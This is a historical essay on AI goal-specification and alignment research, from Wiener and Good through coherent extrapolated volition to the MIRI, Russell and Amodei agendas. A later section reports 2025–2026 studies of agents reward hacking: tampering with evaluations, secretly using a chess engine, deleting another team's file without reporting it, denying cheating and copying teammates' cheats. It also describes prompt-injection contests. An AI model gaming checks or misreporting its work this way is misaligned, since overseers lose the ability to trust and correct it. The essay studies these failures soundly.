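In Williamson's story, Sledge is truly content after the humanoids operate on his brain. If Hibbard rewarded a machine for real happiness, it would therefore have a reason to operate on everyone, even if it could detect happiness perfectly. A better detector can correct errors in measuring happiness, but wanting a machine to maximise only happiness would still be a mistake. Hibbard later moved away from simple rewards and examined the risk that a machine would delude itself in order to score well.

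The two men also disagreed about politics. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard argues that people have to accept their own evolved competitive motives but can design the motives of machines. He feared that intelligent machines would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence among people, and called for a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives. In its list of policies, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* marks regulation with a minus sign and selective support for suitable projects with a plus. Yudkowsky and colleagues later argued that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. This is a serious problem for Hibbard's movement, but the Singularity Institute's own plan required the most careful project to finish first, and competition makes that less likely too.

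### Coherent extrapolated volition

Hibbard wanted machines to respond to how people feel now. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay instead proposes an aim based on what people would want under better conditions. In his basic example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but would not help him. Fred wants box B in another sense, which Yudkowsky calls *volition*.

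A machine would extrapolate each person's volition by working out what that person would want if certain things about them were different:

- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** Somebody who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would find a simpler way after another week of thought.
- **They were more the people they wished to be.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the machine does not count it as part of his volition.
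- **They had grown up further together.** The machine also has to predict how people would influence one another, because nobody develops their values alone.

This handles the case of the smoker who wishes he did not smoke, whom a program that learns from behaviour would misread. But it requires a far more detailed model of the person than anything in inverse reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky suggests that the machine might use a complete readout of Fred's brain, and describes the calculation only as "something complicated".

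He uses three measures of how far the machine can rely on the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's wish is. *Muddle* is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when somebody would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today, who would readily agree with it at a short distance but find it incomprehensible at a long one.

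The machine then looks for *coherence*, which means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong disagreement from others. Yudkowsky writes that a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gives no formula, but the machine could, for example, multiply the share of people by the strength of their preference, from 0 to 10, and by its clarity, from 0 to 1. The 60 per cent, with a strength of 2 and a clarity of 0.3, would score 0.6 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.36. The 10 per cent, with a strength of 9 and a clarity of 0.9, would score 0.1 × 9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and prevail.

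The calculation depends on comparing the strength of one person's wishes with another's, which Gips had called the worst difficulty in programming a utilitarian robot. It also needs a starting rule for weighing wishes. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to extrapolate people's volition "as we wish that extrapolated", so that people's own wishes could revise the rule. But the machine needs a rule to work out those wishes, and different starting rules may lead to different final rules. Burden points out that the essay also leaves open how much agreement is enough.

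Yudkowsky tried to limit the damage from errors by making it easier for the extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. The machine should not push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying existing cheesecake. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

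These safeguards make the proposal more cautious than its name suggests, but they do not settle who is in charge. Yudkowsky thought that a person should not override a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people predict one another badly and like to interfere with others "for their own good". He allowed a machine to override living people's objections to a decision that their extrapolated selves support, but those people would have no way to check whether it had extrapolated correctly. He considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", look at the outcome in advance and veto it, but not change it. The judge would reject an obviously terrible result but might miss a subtly bad one.

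Yudkowsky later withdrew technical details that had been provisional from the start, but he kept the essay's general aim. He joked in the essay that it should not become badly out of date until late June 2004, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. According to a note, this took two days, but the text "isn't too far from the mark". He also described spread, muddle and distance as makeshift ideas that he would probably replace.

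In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues still suggested that people might program an AI to do what they would have told it to do if they knew everything it knows. They thought a fixed list of values would be worse, because an AI built in 1800 with the values of that time might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They also warned that most random changes to a machine's values would be worse than no change. The machine would have to tell moral progress from drift, and they had no algorithm for doing so.

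## How the early warnings and proposals have held up

Nobody has implemented coherent extrapolated volition, so whether it would work remains untested. Some of the other early ideas have been tested, since the dates in several forecasts have passed and AI systems now carry out long tasks for people who cannot watch every step. Picking out the old passages that sound right today would still be a mistake, because anyone who wrote enough about intelligent machines in 1960 was likely to be right about something.

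### What a track record requires

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for old forecasts that could show how well people predict events ten or more years away, and concluded that most of them teach very little. Many are too vague. For example, a 1964 forecast expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and whether that came true depends on whether a chess computer counts as one. A 1972 forecast was specific enough to check. It put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370.

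Forecasters also seldom said how sure they were, which makes their judgement hard to assess. Someone who is right half the time is overconfident if they claim to be 90 per cent sure, but not if they claim 50.

A record of predictions has to include the misses. If 20 writers each make five claims about the future of machines, and each claim has a 10 per cent chance of coming true by luck, about ten of the 100 claims will come true. An anthology of only those ten would make the writers look prescient.

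Warnings, forecasts and methods need different tests. A warning describes what can go wrong under certain conditions, so the test is what happens when those conditions hold. It can be sound even if the harm never happens, because people may have heeded it. A forecast needs a date to be tested against, and a method has to work once somebody builds it.

| Kind | Who and when | Claim or proposal | How it stands in December 2026 |
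|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Wiener, 1960 | A machine may achieve the purpose people stated and miss the one they had | Current AI agents do this in many tests |
| Warning | Wiener, 1960 | People may be too slow to stop a machine before it does irreversible harm | Plausible, but users can undo most of the damage they report |
| Forecast | Good, 1962 | Machines will set off an intelligence explosion in about 1978 | Wrong |
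| Forecast | Wiener, around 1950 | Automation will cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression | Has not happened, but he set no clear deadline |
| Forecast | Samuel, 1962 | AI is not a threat to people | Has no date or measure, so nobody can score it |
| Method | Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | Exact conditions that a machine's plan may not break | Works where engineers can describe every effect of every action |
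| Method | Knox and Stone, 2009 | Programs that learn from people's approval | Widely used in a changed form |
| Method | Yudkowsky, 2004 | Coherent extrapolated volition | Nobody has built it |

### What experts thought in 1972 and 2009

The earliest known poll of experts on these questions appears in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) by Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh. The 67 respondents, British and American computer scientists in or close to the field, estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. They also said whether success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life or make it wither, and how great the risk was that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs.

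Muehlhauser (2016), a study of old AI forecasts, reports when respondents to a 1972 poll expected human-level systems: 27 per cent within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. Almost three quarters of the answers could still come true when Grace (2015) discussed the poll in *Michie and overoptimism*. The 50 years ran out in 2022, when few people would have said that such a system existed, so only the answers of the 42 per cent can still come true. They deserve limited credit, because "more than 50 years" sets no latest date.

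Most respondents thought that success would enhance human culture. Of those who answered the question about a takeover, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie does not say how many people answered. Both Samuel's confidence and the worry he had dismissed were therefore common among experts. The question set no date and asked for no probability, so the answers show roughly how worried people were but cannot be judged right or wrong. One person might call a 2 per cent chance substantial, while another might call it negligible.

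AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, leaves open in its *Michie Survey* whether Michie ran the poll himself. Archives examined by Powell (2023) in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* connect him to it more firmly. In June 1972 Michie gave the same questions to the participants in a conference he had organised at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, on both the first day and the last. The ten official participants were nine computer researchers, including John McCarthy, and a Scottish banker.

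An early list of dangers has aged well. People might lose their freedom as machines took over decisions, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Networks that run cities might disregard human values, and countries might compete ruthlessly to develop machine intelligence. Michie's article suggests countermeasures such as audits of computer programs, research on programs that can understand other programs, and lessons for users.

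The group did not commit itself to any of this. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and the participants signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell calls this reason disingenuous, since they had speculated freely for days. She attributes the delay partly to money, because a British government review was about to recommend moving funds away from work like Michie's. That explanation fits Michie's caution in 1972, but he later proposed a two-year study and tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976. It explains less of the caution of McCarthy, who expected AI itself to help people foresee the results of their policies.

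In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and discussed the pace of progress, possible loss of control, nearer-term disruption, and ethical and legal problems. Their interim report summarised the panel's overall mood without tallying individual views. Most panellists were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control, but they agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable.

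It is hard to tell from this whether experts had become less worried since 1972. Horvitz chose the panel's members, who talked to one another before the report appeared, while Michie's respondents ticked answers on a form. The panel's recommendation is easier to compare, and is close to what Michie suggested 36 years earlier.

### Studies that looked back

Good's forecasts were unusually clear, which makes it easy to see that they were wrong. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for an ultraintelligent machine, and by 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he expected one in about 1994, give or take ten years. Herbert Simon expected in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. These errors show that the two men could not predict when such machines would arrive, but they have no bearing on Good's other claim, that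 the aim people gave the machines would matter a great deal.

Lists of failed predictions need checking too. Critics often quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable within 20 years of "doing any work that a man can do", but Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying it. About 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in the collection Muehlhauser studied came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews by one person in 2011 and 2012. Agreement within such groups is weak evidence, because people who know one another tend to share assumptions.

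The best-known verdict on Wiener comes from a project that asked whether people can usefully prepare for events decades away. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013), in *Can we know what to do about AI?*, published the emails in which Jonah Sinick reported on historical cases. Sinick called Wiener's views "naive", which a reader could easily take as a judgement on the warning about machines' purposes. In fact, Sinick set the 1960 article aside because its predictions were not specific enough to check. He added that he could not find anything later by Wiener on the subject, so he had missed *God and Golem, Inc.*

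Wiener expected automation to make low-skilled workers unemployable unless society took counter-measures, and he tried to persuade union leaders to resist automation. Sinick called his views on unemployment "naive" because he thought Wiener had overlooked how markets adjust. Sinick relied on another author's summary of Wiener's views and acknowledged that a closer reading might show them to be more sophisticated.

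According to the project summary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Wiener also did not seem to have changed his mind much in response to evidence. When a reader asked which evidence, Sinick answered that he no longer remembered and might not have had a good reason for the remark, which came mostly from a general belief that people seldom seek out other views. The reader also noted that Wiener had stopped writing about unemployment by 1960, which suggests that he may have changed his mind. Sinick replied that, either way, the main lesson was that Wiener's forecast about jobs does not show that predicting anything about AI is impossible.

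Another of Sinick's cases shows that people can understand a mechanism and still give bad advice. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius published a formula, which scientists still use, for how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. But he expected the warming to benefit humanity, so people who followed his reasoning would have had a reason to burn more coal.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had acted on a distant problem rather than only predicting it. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of 10, giving the most weight to how early people had acted and how little feedback they had while working on a solution. None was a clear example of such action, but six seemed worth a closer look. The highest score, 7.11, went to early action on antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming had warned about in 1945.

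The standard of comparison was the case of the physicist Leo Szilard, who kept his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret from the Nazis. His case scored 7.24. Sinick had rejected it in 2013 because he thought the danger was obvious. The scores are also very rough, and on a generous reading more than half of the cases might have scored higher than Szilard's.

The leads did not include any early work on AI. The most useful result here is that people preparing for a distant threat nearly always had some feedback. AI Impacts considered two explanations, that feedback is generally abundant or that AI is an unusual case without it. Lenat's H59 and Sims's falling towers support the first, at least for reward hacking, because they gave researchers small, harmless examples of the problem decades before it mattered commercially.

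A critic complained that Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, was "cherry picked" because it left out the many qualified people who doubted the danger. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, where the timeline ends. The critic replied that people do not bother to attack an idea before it becomes popular. Both overlooked Samuel, who had attacked Wiener's warning in *Science* in 1960.

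Muehlhauser's timeline omits Samuel, Wiener and Michie's poll, so the complaint is justified. But it also leaves out one of the believers' strongest warnings, so the selection did not simply favour them. Muehlhauser wanted to record when new ideas first appeared. That is a reasonable way to write a history, but nobody can use it to work out how often early authors were right.

### Misstated objectives in 2025 and 2026

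Wiener's warning would be doubtful if capable machines reliably did what people meant, even when the instruction or the score left something out. Researchers can now check this by giving AI agents long tasks that a computer grades. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which is very nearly Wiener's distinction.

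Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, in 62.8 per cent. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it. Weld and Etzioni had imagined almost the same accident in 1994 to explain why software needs a version of the First Law of Robotics.

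Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, or probed the marking software for answers. Most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

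Some of this behaviour comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a game would measure "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, it never used the engine in five further games, and it lost. Five games is a small sample, since a model that still cheated 30 per cent of the time would play all five honestly about one time in six. Even so, the drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is large, and it followed from stating the purpose more completely, as Wiener advised.

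Clearer instructions do not always stop a model from cheating. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes an experiment in which four models attempted a sorting task that was impossible in some versions. The models often tampered with the evaluation even when the instructions explicitly forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. Since the instructions were clear, the fault probably lies in training, where developers reward models for passing automatic checks. The misstated objective would then be the training score, which users cannot correct by writing more careful requests.

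None of these rates shows how often agents cheat in ordinary use, because the researchers design or choose tasks where cheating is possible and tempting. Other tests found less cheating. On 40 cybersecurity tasks, the US standards agency NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found a solution online, one for o3, and none for the other models it checked. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent shows that cheating is not an inevitable result of making models capable. The British institute attributes it largely to how developers train them.

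Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints from public posts, which an AI program sorted into overlapping types. Only 6 per cent concern reward hacking, while 43 per cent concern agents that did more than people wanted. The program rated 79 per cent of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about tasks that went well, so these percentages describe only the complaints, not how agents behave in general.

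Wiener's account of the mechanism has held up well. The evidence is weaker for his fear of a sudden, irrevocable disaster, partly because people still give few machines the power to cause one.

### Samuel's denial

Samuel had answered that machines have no will, and that any intentions they seem to have are the programmer's own or follow from those by rules the programmer has specified. Current evidence does not refute his claim that machines have no will. When the British institute AISI uses the word "cheating", it does not necessarily mean that a model intends to deceive. A program can take the easiest route to a high score without wanting anything, as Sims's creatures did.

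Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from fits modern systems badly. No programmer told GPT-6 Astra to start a chess engine and keep quiet about it, or wrote rules from which anyone could have derived this behaviour. It was a by-product of training, which adjusted a huge quantity of numbers until the model did well on many tasks. A defender of Samuel could reply that people chose the data and the scoring used in training, so the behaviour still came only from what they put in. This is true, but it would be equally true of a machine that did something catastrophic, so it gives no reassurance.

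Michie made a similar point in 1973. He wrote that Samuel's checkers program, which had come to play far better than Samuel, had helped discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

Samuel's expectation that people's understanding would keep pace with their machines has held up worst. The British institute tried to detect cheating by questioning the models and by reading their written reasoning, but each method missed some of it.

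### Methods that survived and methods that people dropped

Learning from human judgement has become a standard part of building AI. Companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a model to predict these preferences, and reward a chatbot for answers that the model rates highly. Knox and Stone had named hidden behaviour as a problem for TAMER, and it remains a weakness, because a person may prefer an answer without knowing that the chatbot cheated to produce it.

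Written rules have also returned. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long statements of how their models should behave and use them in training. A language model has to interpret its principles and may fail to follow them, but it can apply a word like "harm" to cases nobody listed. Clarke had thought any robot would need that ability.

Many programming agents ask for permission before they run a risky command, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Bainbridge's objection also applies here, since a user who approves a hundred harmless commands may not read the next one. Michie suggested audits, which Gray Swan and the British institute now carry out through their tests. Researchers also use language models to check other models' work, though Efroni warns that both language models and human inspectors can be unreliable judges.

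Other approaches have little place in today's AI assistants, which developers do not build around a search through random settings, as in Ashby's homeostat, or a small table of scored duties, as in MedEthEx. Some of these unused ideas were too limited for general tasks, and others, like coherent extrapolated volition, were never precise enough to program, so their disuse does not prove that they were wrong.

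### Failures that early writers did not describe

Two common problems seem to be missing from the best-known early work, though a forgotten story may have foreseen them. One is prompt injection, in which a stranger hides an instruction in a web page or an email and an AI agent obeys it while reading the text for its user. In *The Naked Sun*, Asimov imagined a person who misleads robots by dividing a murder into innocent-looking orders, but those robots knew they were receiving orders. A language model takes in its user's request and a stranger's web page as the same kind of text. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 such attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all.

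Agents also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When they knew that passing the visible tests was enough and nobody had submitted anything yet, 33 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem, with no earlier work to look at, 70 per cent of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

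I. J. Good expected machines to cooperate but did not consider that they might pick up bad habits from each other's work. Lenat could deal with H59 by changing the one program that contained it. But a cheat in a shared record can spread to agents that would not have thought of it themselves, even after someone has caught it.

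## Whether an earlier record would have changed later research priorities

By 2014 the older work on machine goals included theorems, experiments and working programs as well as stories and warnings. Researchers who then drew up agendas for AI alignment used only a little of it. Knowing more might have led them to choose different problems, depending on what kind of record they lacked.

An earlier record could have meant wider knowledge of the old texts, so that a researcher starting out in 2010 would have read Wiener, Good and Bainbridge. It could also have meant a list of tested predictions about machines and how each turned out, including the failures. Or it could have meant a continuous research community with students, conferences and shared methods, in which somebody who found a problem in 1983 could hand on a partly solved version ten years later.

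A research community and a public record can exist without each other. The Extropians, a group of futurists, started a mailing list in 1991. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reports that its members proposed many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. But they had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so there was no public record of them. Good's articles were available to anyone, but nobody formed the association he proposed in 1970.

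### What three agendas chose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released its research agenda on 23 December 2014 with a short announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), describes three challenges: building a machine that reliably pursues the goals people give it, specifying good goals, and making sure the machine helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

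"Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" covers six topics. Four concern reliable reasoning: how a machine should model a world that contains the machine itself, how it should evaluate actions it will not take, how it should reason about logical consequences it has not had time to work out, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The other two are accepting correction and learning what people value.

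Soares and Fallenstein wanted topics that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular. They used the history of computer chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate with practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people needed a similar theory of intelligent machines before building very capable ones.

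Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015, took a broader view. Their priorities include employment, law, privacy and autonomous weapons, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support. On the technical side, they list

- verification, or proving that a system meets its specification;
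- validity, or making sure that a system that meets its specification does not behave badly;
- security against attackers;
- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system after it starts running.

Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner whose objective is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again.

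In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues looked for problems that were ready for experiments and illustrated five with an office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because its owners can seldom check its decisions |
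| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Change of surroundings | Use methods from an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

They set superintelligence aside on purpose, because they thought that discussing extreme scenarios could make the subject needlessly speculative.

### The older work they cited

All three groups cited much old work. Soares and Fallenstein list 56 works, 29 of them from before 2010, but most of these are about logic, probability and decision theory. Only about seven concern the goals or control of machines. Amodei and colleagues list 170 works, about 50 of them from before 2010. These are mostly about statistics and machine learning, and again only about seven concern machine goals or control.

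| Agenda | Older work on machine goals and control that it cites | Older work that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein | Good, Vinge, Weld and Etzioni, Ng and Russell, Omohundro, Yudkowsky | Wiener, Turing, Simon, Bainbridge |
| Russell and colleagues | Good, Vinge, Weld and Etzioni, Russell's 1998 paper, Ng and Russell, Parasuraman and colleagues, Omohundro, Wallach and Allen | Wiener, Simon, Bainbridge, Kerr |
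| Amodei and colleagues | Weld and Etzioni, Ng and Russell, Goodhart, Yudkowsky | Wiener, Good, Turing, Simon, Bainbridge, Kerr, Knox and Stone |

Two of the agendas, one by Soares and Fallenstein and the other by Amodei and colleagues, use the same example of a program that exploits its task. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an evolutionary program, given the task of producing an oscillating circuit, had made a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The two agendas had very different aims, so the shared example may mean that few others were in circulation. Neither mentions Lenat's H59, Sims's falling towers or the circling bicycle.

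Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper is the best test of whether knowing an old text makes a difference, because all three groups cite it. Soares and Fallenstein quote its sentence that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe, and Russell and colleagues quote the same sentence. But none of the three groups uses the paper's conditions on plans.

This is surprising in the case of Amodei and colleagues, who discuss a closely related method. One way to limit side effects is to penalise a machine for every difference between the world's present state and its starting state. If the hospital robot loses 1 point for each door that is not as it was at the start of the night, and nurses open six doors, the robot can recover 6 points by shutting them. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a machine resists other people's changes as well as its own. They suggest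 comparing the present state with what would have happened if the machine had stayed passive. The nurses would have opened the doors anyway, so the robot would lose no points for them. But staying passive is not always harmless, for instance if the robot is carrying something heavy.

Weld and Etzioni had foreseen a similar difficulty with programs that tidy up after other people. Amodei and colleagues mention Weld and Etzioni's paper only in a survey of related efforts, and describe it as mainly about classical planning. That is a fair reason not to borrow its algorithm, which needs a complete list of what each action does, because many learning systems have no such list. So researchers can know an old paper and admire its aim, yet get little technical help from it.

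### What wider reading might have added

In 2012 a reader of *AI Risk & Opportunity* told its compiler, Luke Muehlhauser, that the timeline might not have been worth his time. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce hero worship and help people estimate how often others reach the same conclusions independently. He had also thought there was "a remote chance" of finding a good idea he had not met elsewhere, but he found none.

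His remark is good evidence about the texts in the timeline, which ends in 1993 and covers only AI as a possible catastrophe. The timeline leaves out Kalman's theorem, Keeney and Raiffa's interviews and Bainbridge's paper, so his remark is no evidence about them. Muehlhauser also worked at an institute whose members had discussed Good's ideas for years, so he had already met those ideas elsewhere. Someone who read Good in 1985 without such colleagues might have learned much more.

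The timeline contains cases of repeated, and possibly independent, discovery. John von Neumann said in a 1949 lecture that machines above a certain complexity could build ever more complex machines in a process that "can become explosive". Good described an intelligence explosion ten years later. In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program comes to seek survival and resources, then fakes its own death to grow in secret. Omohundro made a general argument about such tendencies three decades later.

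Losing an old statement of an idea does little harm if people keep arriving at the idea on their own. They are more likely to do so with warnings than with experimental results. A researcher can work out by reasoning alone that a machine might resist being unplugged, but needs experiments to learn how long a person can watch a quiet display before missing something. Later researchers would therefore probably have benefited most from reading more human-factors research, which histories of AI risk usually leave out.

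### What a record of predictions might have added

Russell and colleagues cite only two past predictions, both to show that nobody should be confident that AI will fail to surpass people. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction, and Britain's Astronomer Royal dismissed interplanetary travel in 1956.

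A fuller record would have included Good's date of 1978 for an ultraintelligent machine, which would have counted against confident optimists as well as confident sceptics. Such a record would hardly have changed the research agendas, because the researchers had tried not to depend on dates. Soares and Fallenstein thought their topics would be useful whether very capable machines were ten years away or a hundred. Russell and colleagues compared their proposal to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that already arose in existing systems or soon might.

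A record of how often programs had exploited their scores would have been more useful than a record of dates. Amodei and colleagues expected some readers to see each faulty objective as one designer's mistake rather than a subject for research. They answered that such faults have general causes. For example, a machine can usually observe only part of what it is supposed to achieve, and a measure that usually correlates with success may stop doing so when a machine pushes it to an extreme.

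If somebody had followed 200 experiments with learning programs from 1980 to 2010 and found exploits in 40, critics could not easily have blamed them on a few careless people. Nobody kept such a count, and we don't know how many experiments produced the 90 stories that Lehman and colleagues later collected. But Amodei and colleagues included reward hacking in their list of AI safety problems without a count. Having one would more likely have persuaded other people to work on the problem sooner than changed which problems this group chose.

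### What a research community might have added

The association Good proposed never formed, which shows that publishing a proposal was not enough to create one. Its failure to form does not establish that an earlier record would have made no difference, because we cannot tell from it what the association would have achieved. Problems with a continuous line of research provide other evidence.

The amount of existing research affected how far Amodei and colleagues could develop each of their five problems, but not whether they included it. They called safe exploration probably the most studied of the five, referred readers to two existing reviews, and described methods in some detail, such as letting a flying robot experiment only when it is far from the ground. For side effects and reward hacking, they offered what they called preliminary ideas.

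Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it off their list of research topics because many people already worked on it. If researchers had studied misstated objectives continuously since 1960, Soares and Fallenstein might have left out value learning for the same reason, freeing them to work on something else.

Stuart Russell's work is the clearest case of earlier methods leading to a later research problem. He named inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 as a way to infer a reward from behaviour, and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000. Fifteen years later, Russell and colleagues recommended it as a possible way for very capable machines to learn human values. In 2016 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel had also worked on learning from demonstrations before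 2010.

The cooperative version treats a person and a robot as players who receive the same reward. At first only the person knows what the reward is. The robot therefore has a reason to watch and ask, and the person has a reason to teach instead of just doing the task well.

The same idea gives a robot a reason to accept an off switch. Suppose the hospital robot is about to move a bed. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the nurse would value the move at 10 and a 40 per cent chance that the move would do harm, valued at −20.

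| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Moves the bed at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits, and lets the nurse switch it off if she objects | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best to wait as long as it is uncertain and the nurse judges well. Yudkowsky's 2001 design, in which a machine doubts its stated objective, was close to this, but he had no algorithm, whereas Russell's group could build on 16 years of algorithms. Amodei and colleagues listed the cooperative method as a possible remedy for side effects, although they thought practical systems were a long way off.

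This is good evidence that a continuous line of methods can steer research, but it is limited because Russell naturally knew his own work and his 1998 paper was about animals and teaching, not dangerous machines. Roboticists kept using the methods for their own reasons, so a community devoted to controlling AI was not necessary, although somebody had to connect the methods to that problem later. Soares and Fallenstein, who were outside Russell's group, made the same connection and called inverse reinforcement learning "a good start".

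### Old problems that the agendas treated lightly

An earlier record would have been most likely to make a difference in subjects with a substantial literature that the agendas barely used, such as human monitoring. Russell and colleagues cite Parasuraman and colleagues and recommend research on handing control between people and automated vehicles. But their section on this is only two short paragraphs and does not mention that people lose skill and attention as machines improve.

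Amodei and colleagues treat the difficulty of supervision mainly as a lack of time to judge everything a program does. They suggest experiments in which the program sees its true reward on only a tenth of its attempts. Suppose a program makes 1,000 attempts, 50 of them bad, and a supervisor checks 100, including 5 bad ones. An attentive supervisor catches all 5. One who has been watching for hours might miss 2, and the program then learns that these were good. If the supervisor kept missing two in five, checking all 1,000 attempts would still leave 20 bad ones marked as good. Bainbridge's paper would have suggested testing the supervisor as well as the program.

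Russell and colleagues give one clause to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. A related idea returned at MIRI in Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, a machine that picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options. In the earlier example, the hospital robot had 1,000 plans, 10 of which exploited the scanner. If it picks at random from the top fifth, it chooses among 200 plans, so the risk of an exploit is at most 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. Simon's threshold gives no such limit, because if it is set high enough, only exploits meet it. Amodei and colleagues cite Taylor's paper but not Simon's. Researchers took up a version of the old idea and improved it, and knowing Simon's version better would probably have helped them little.

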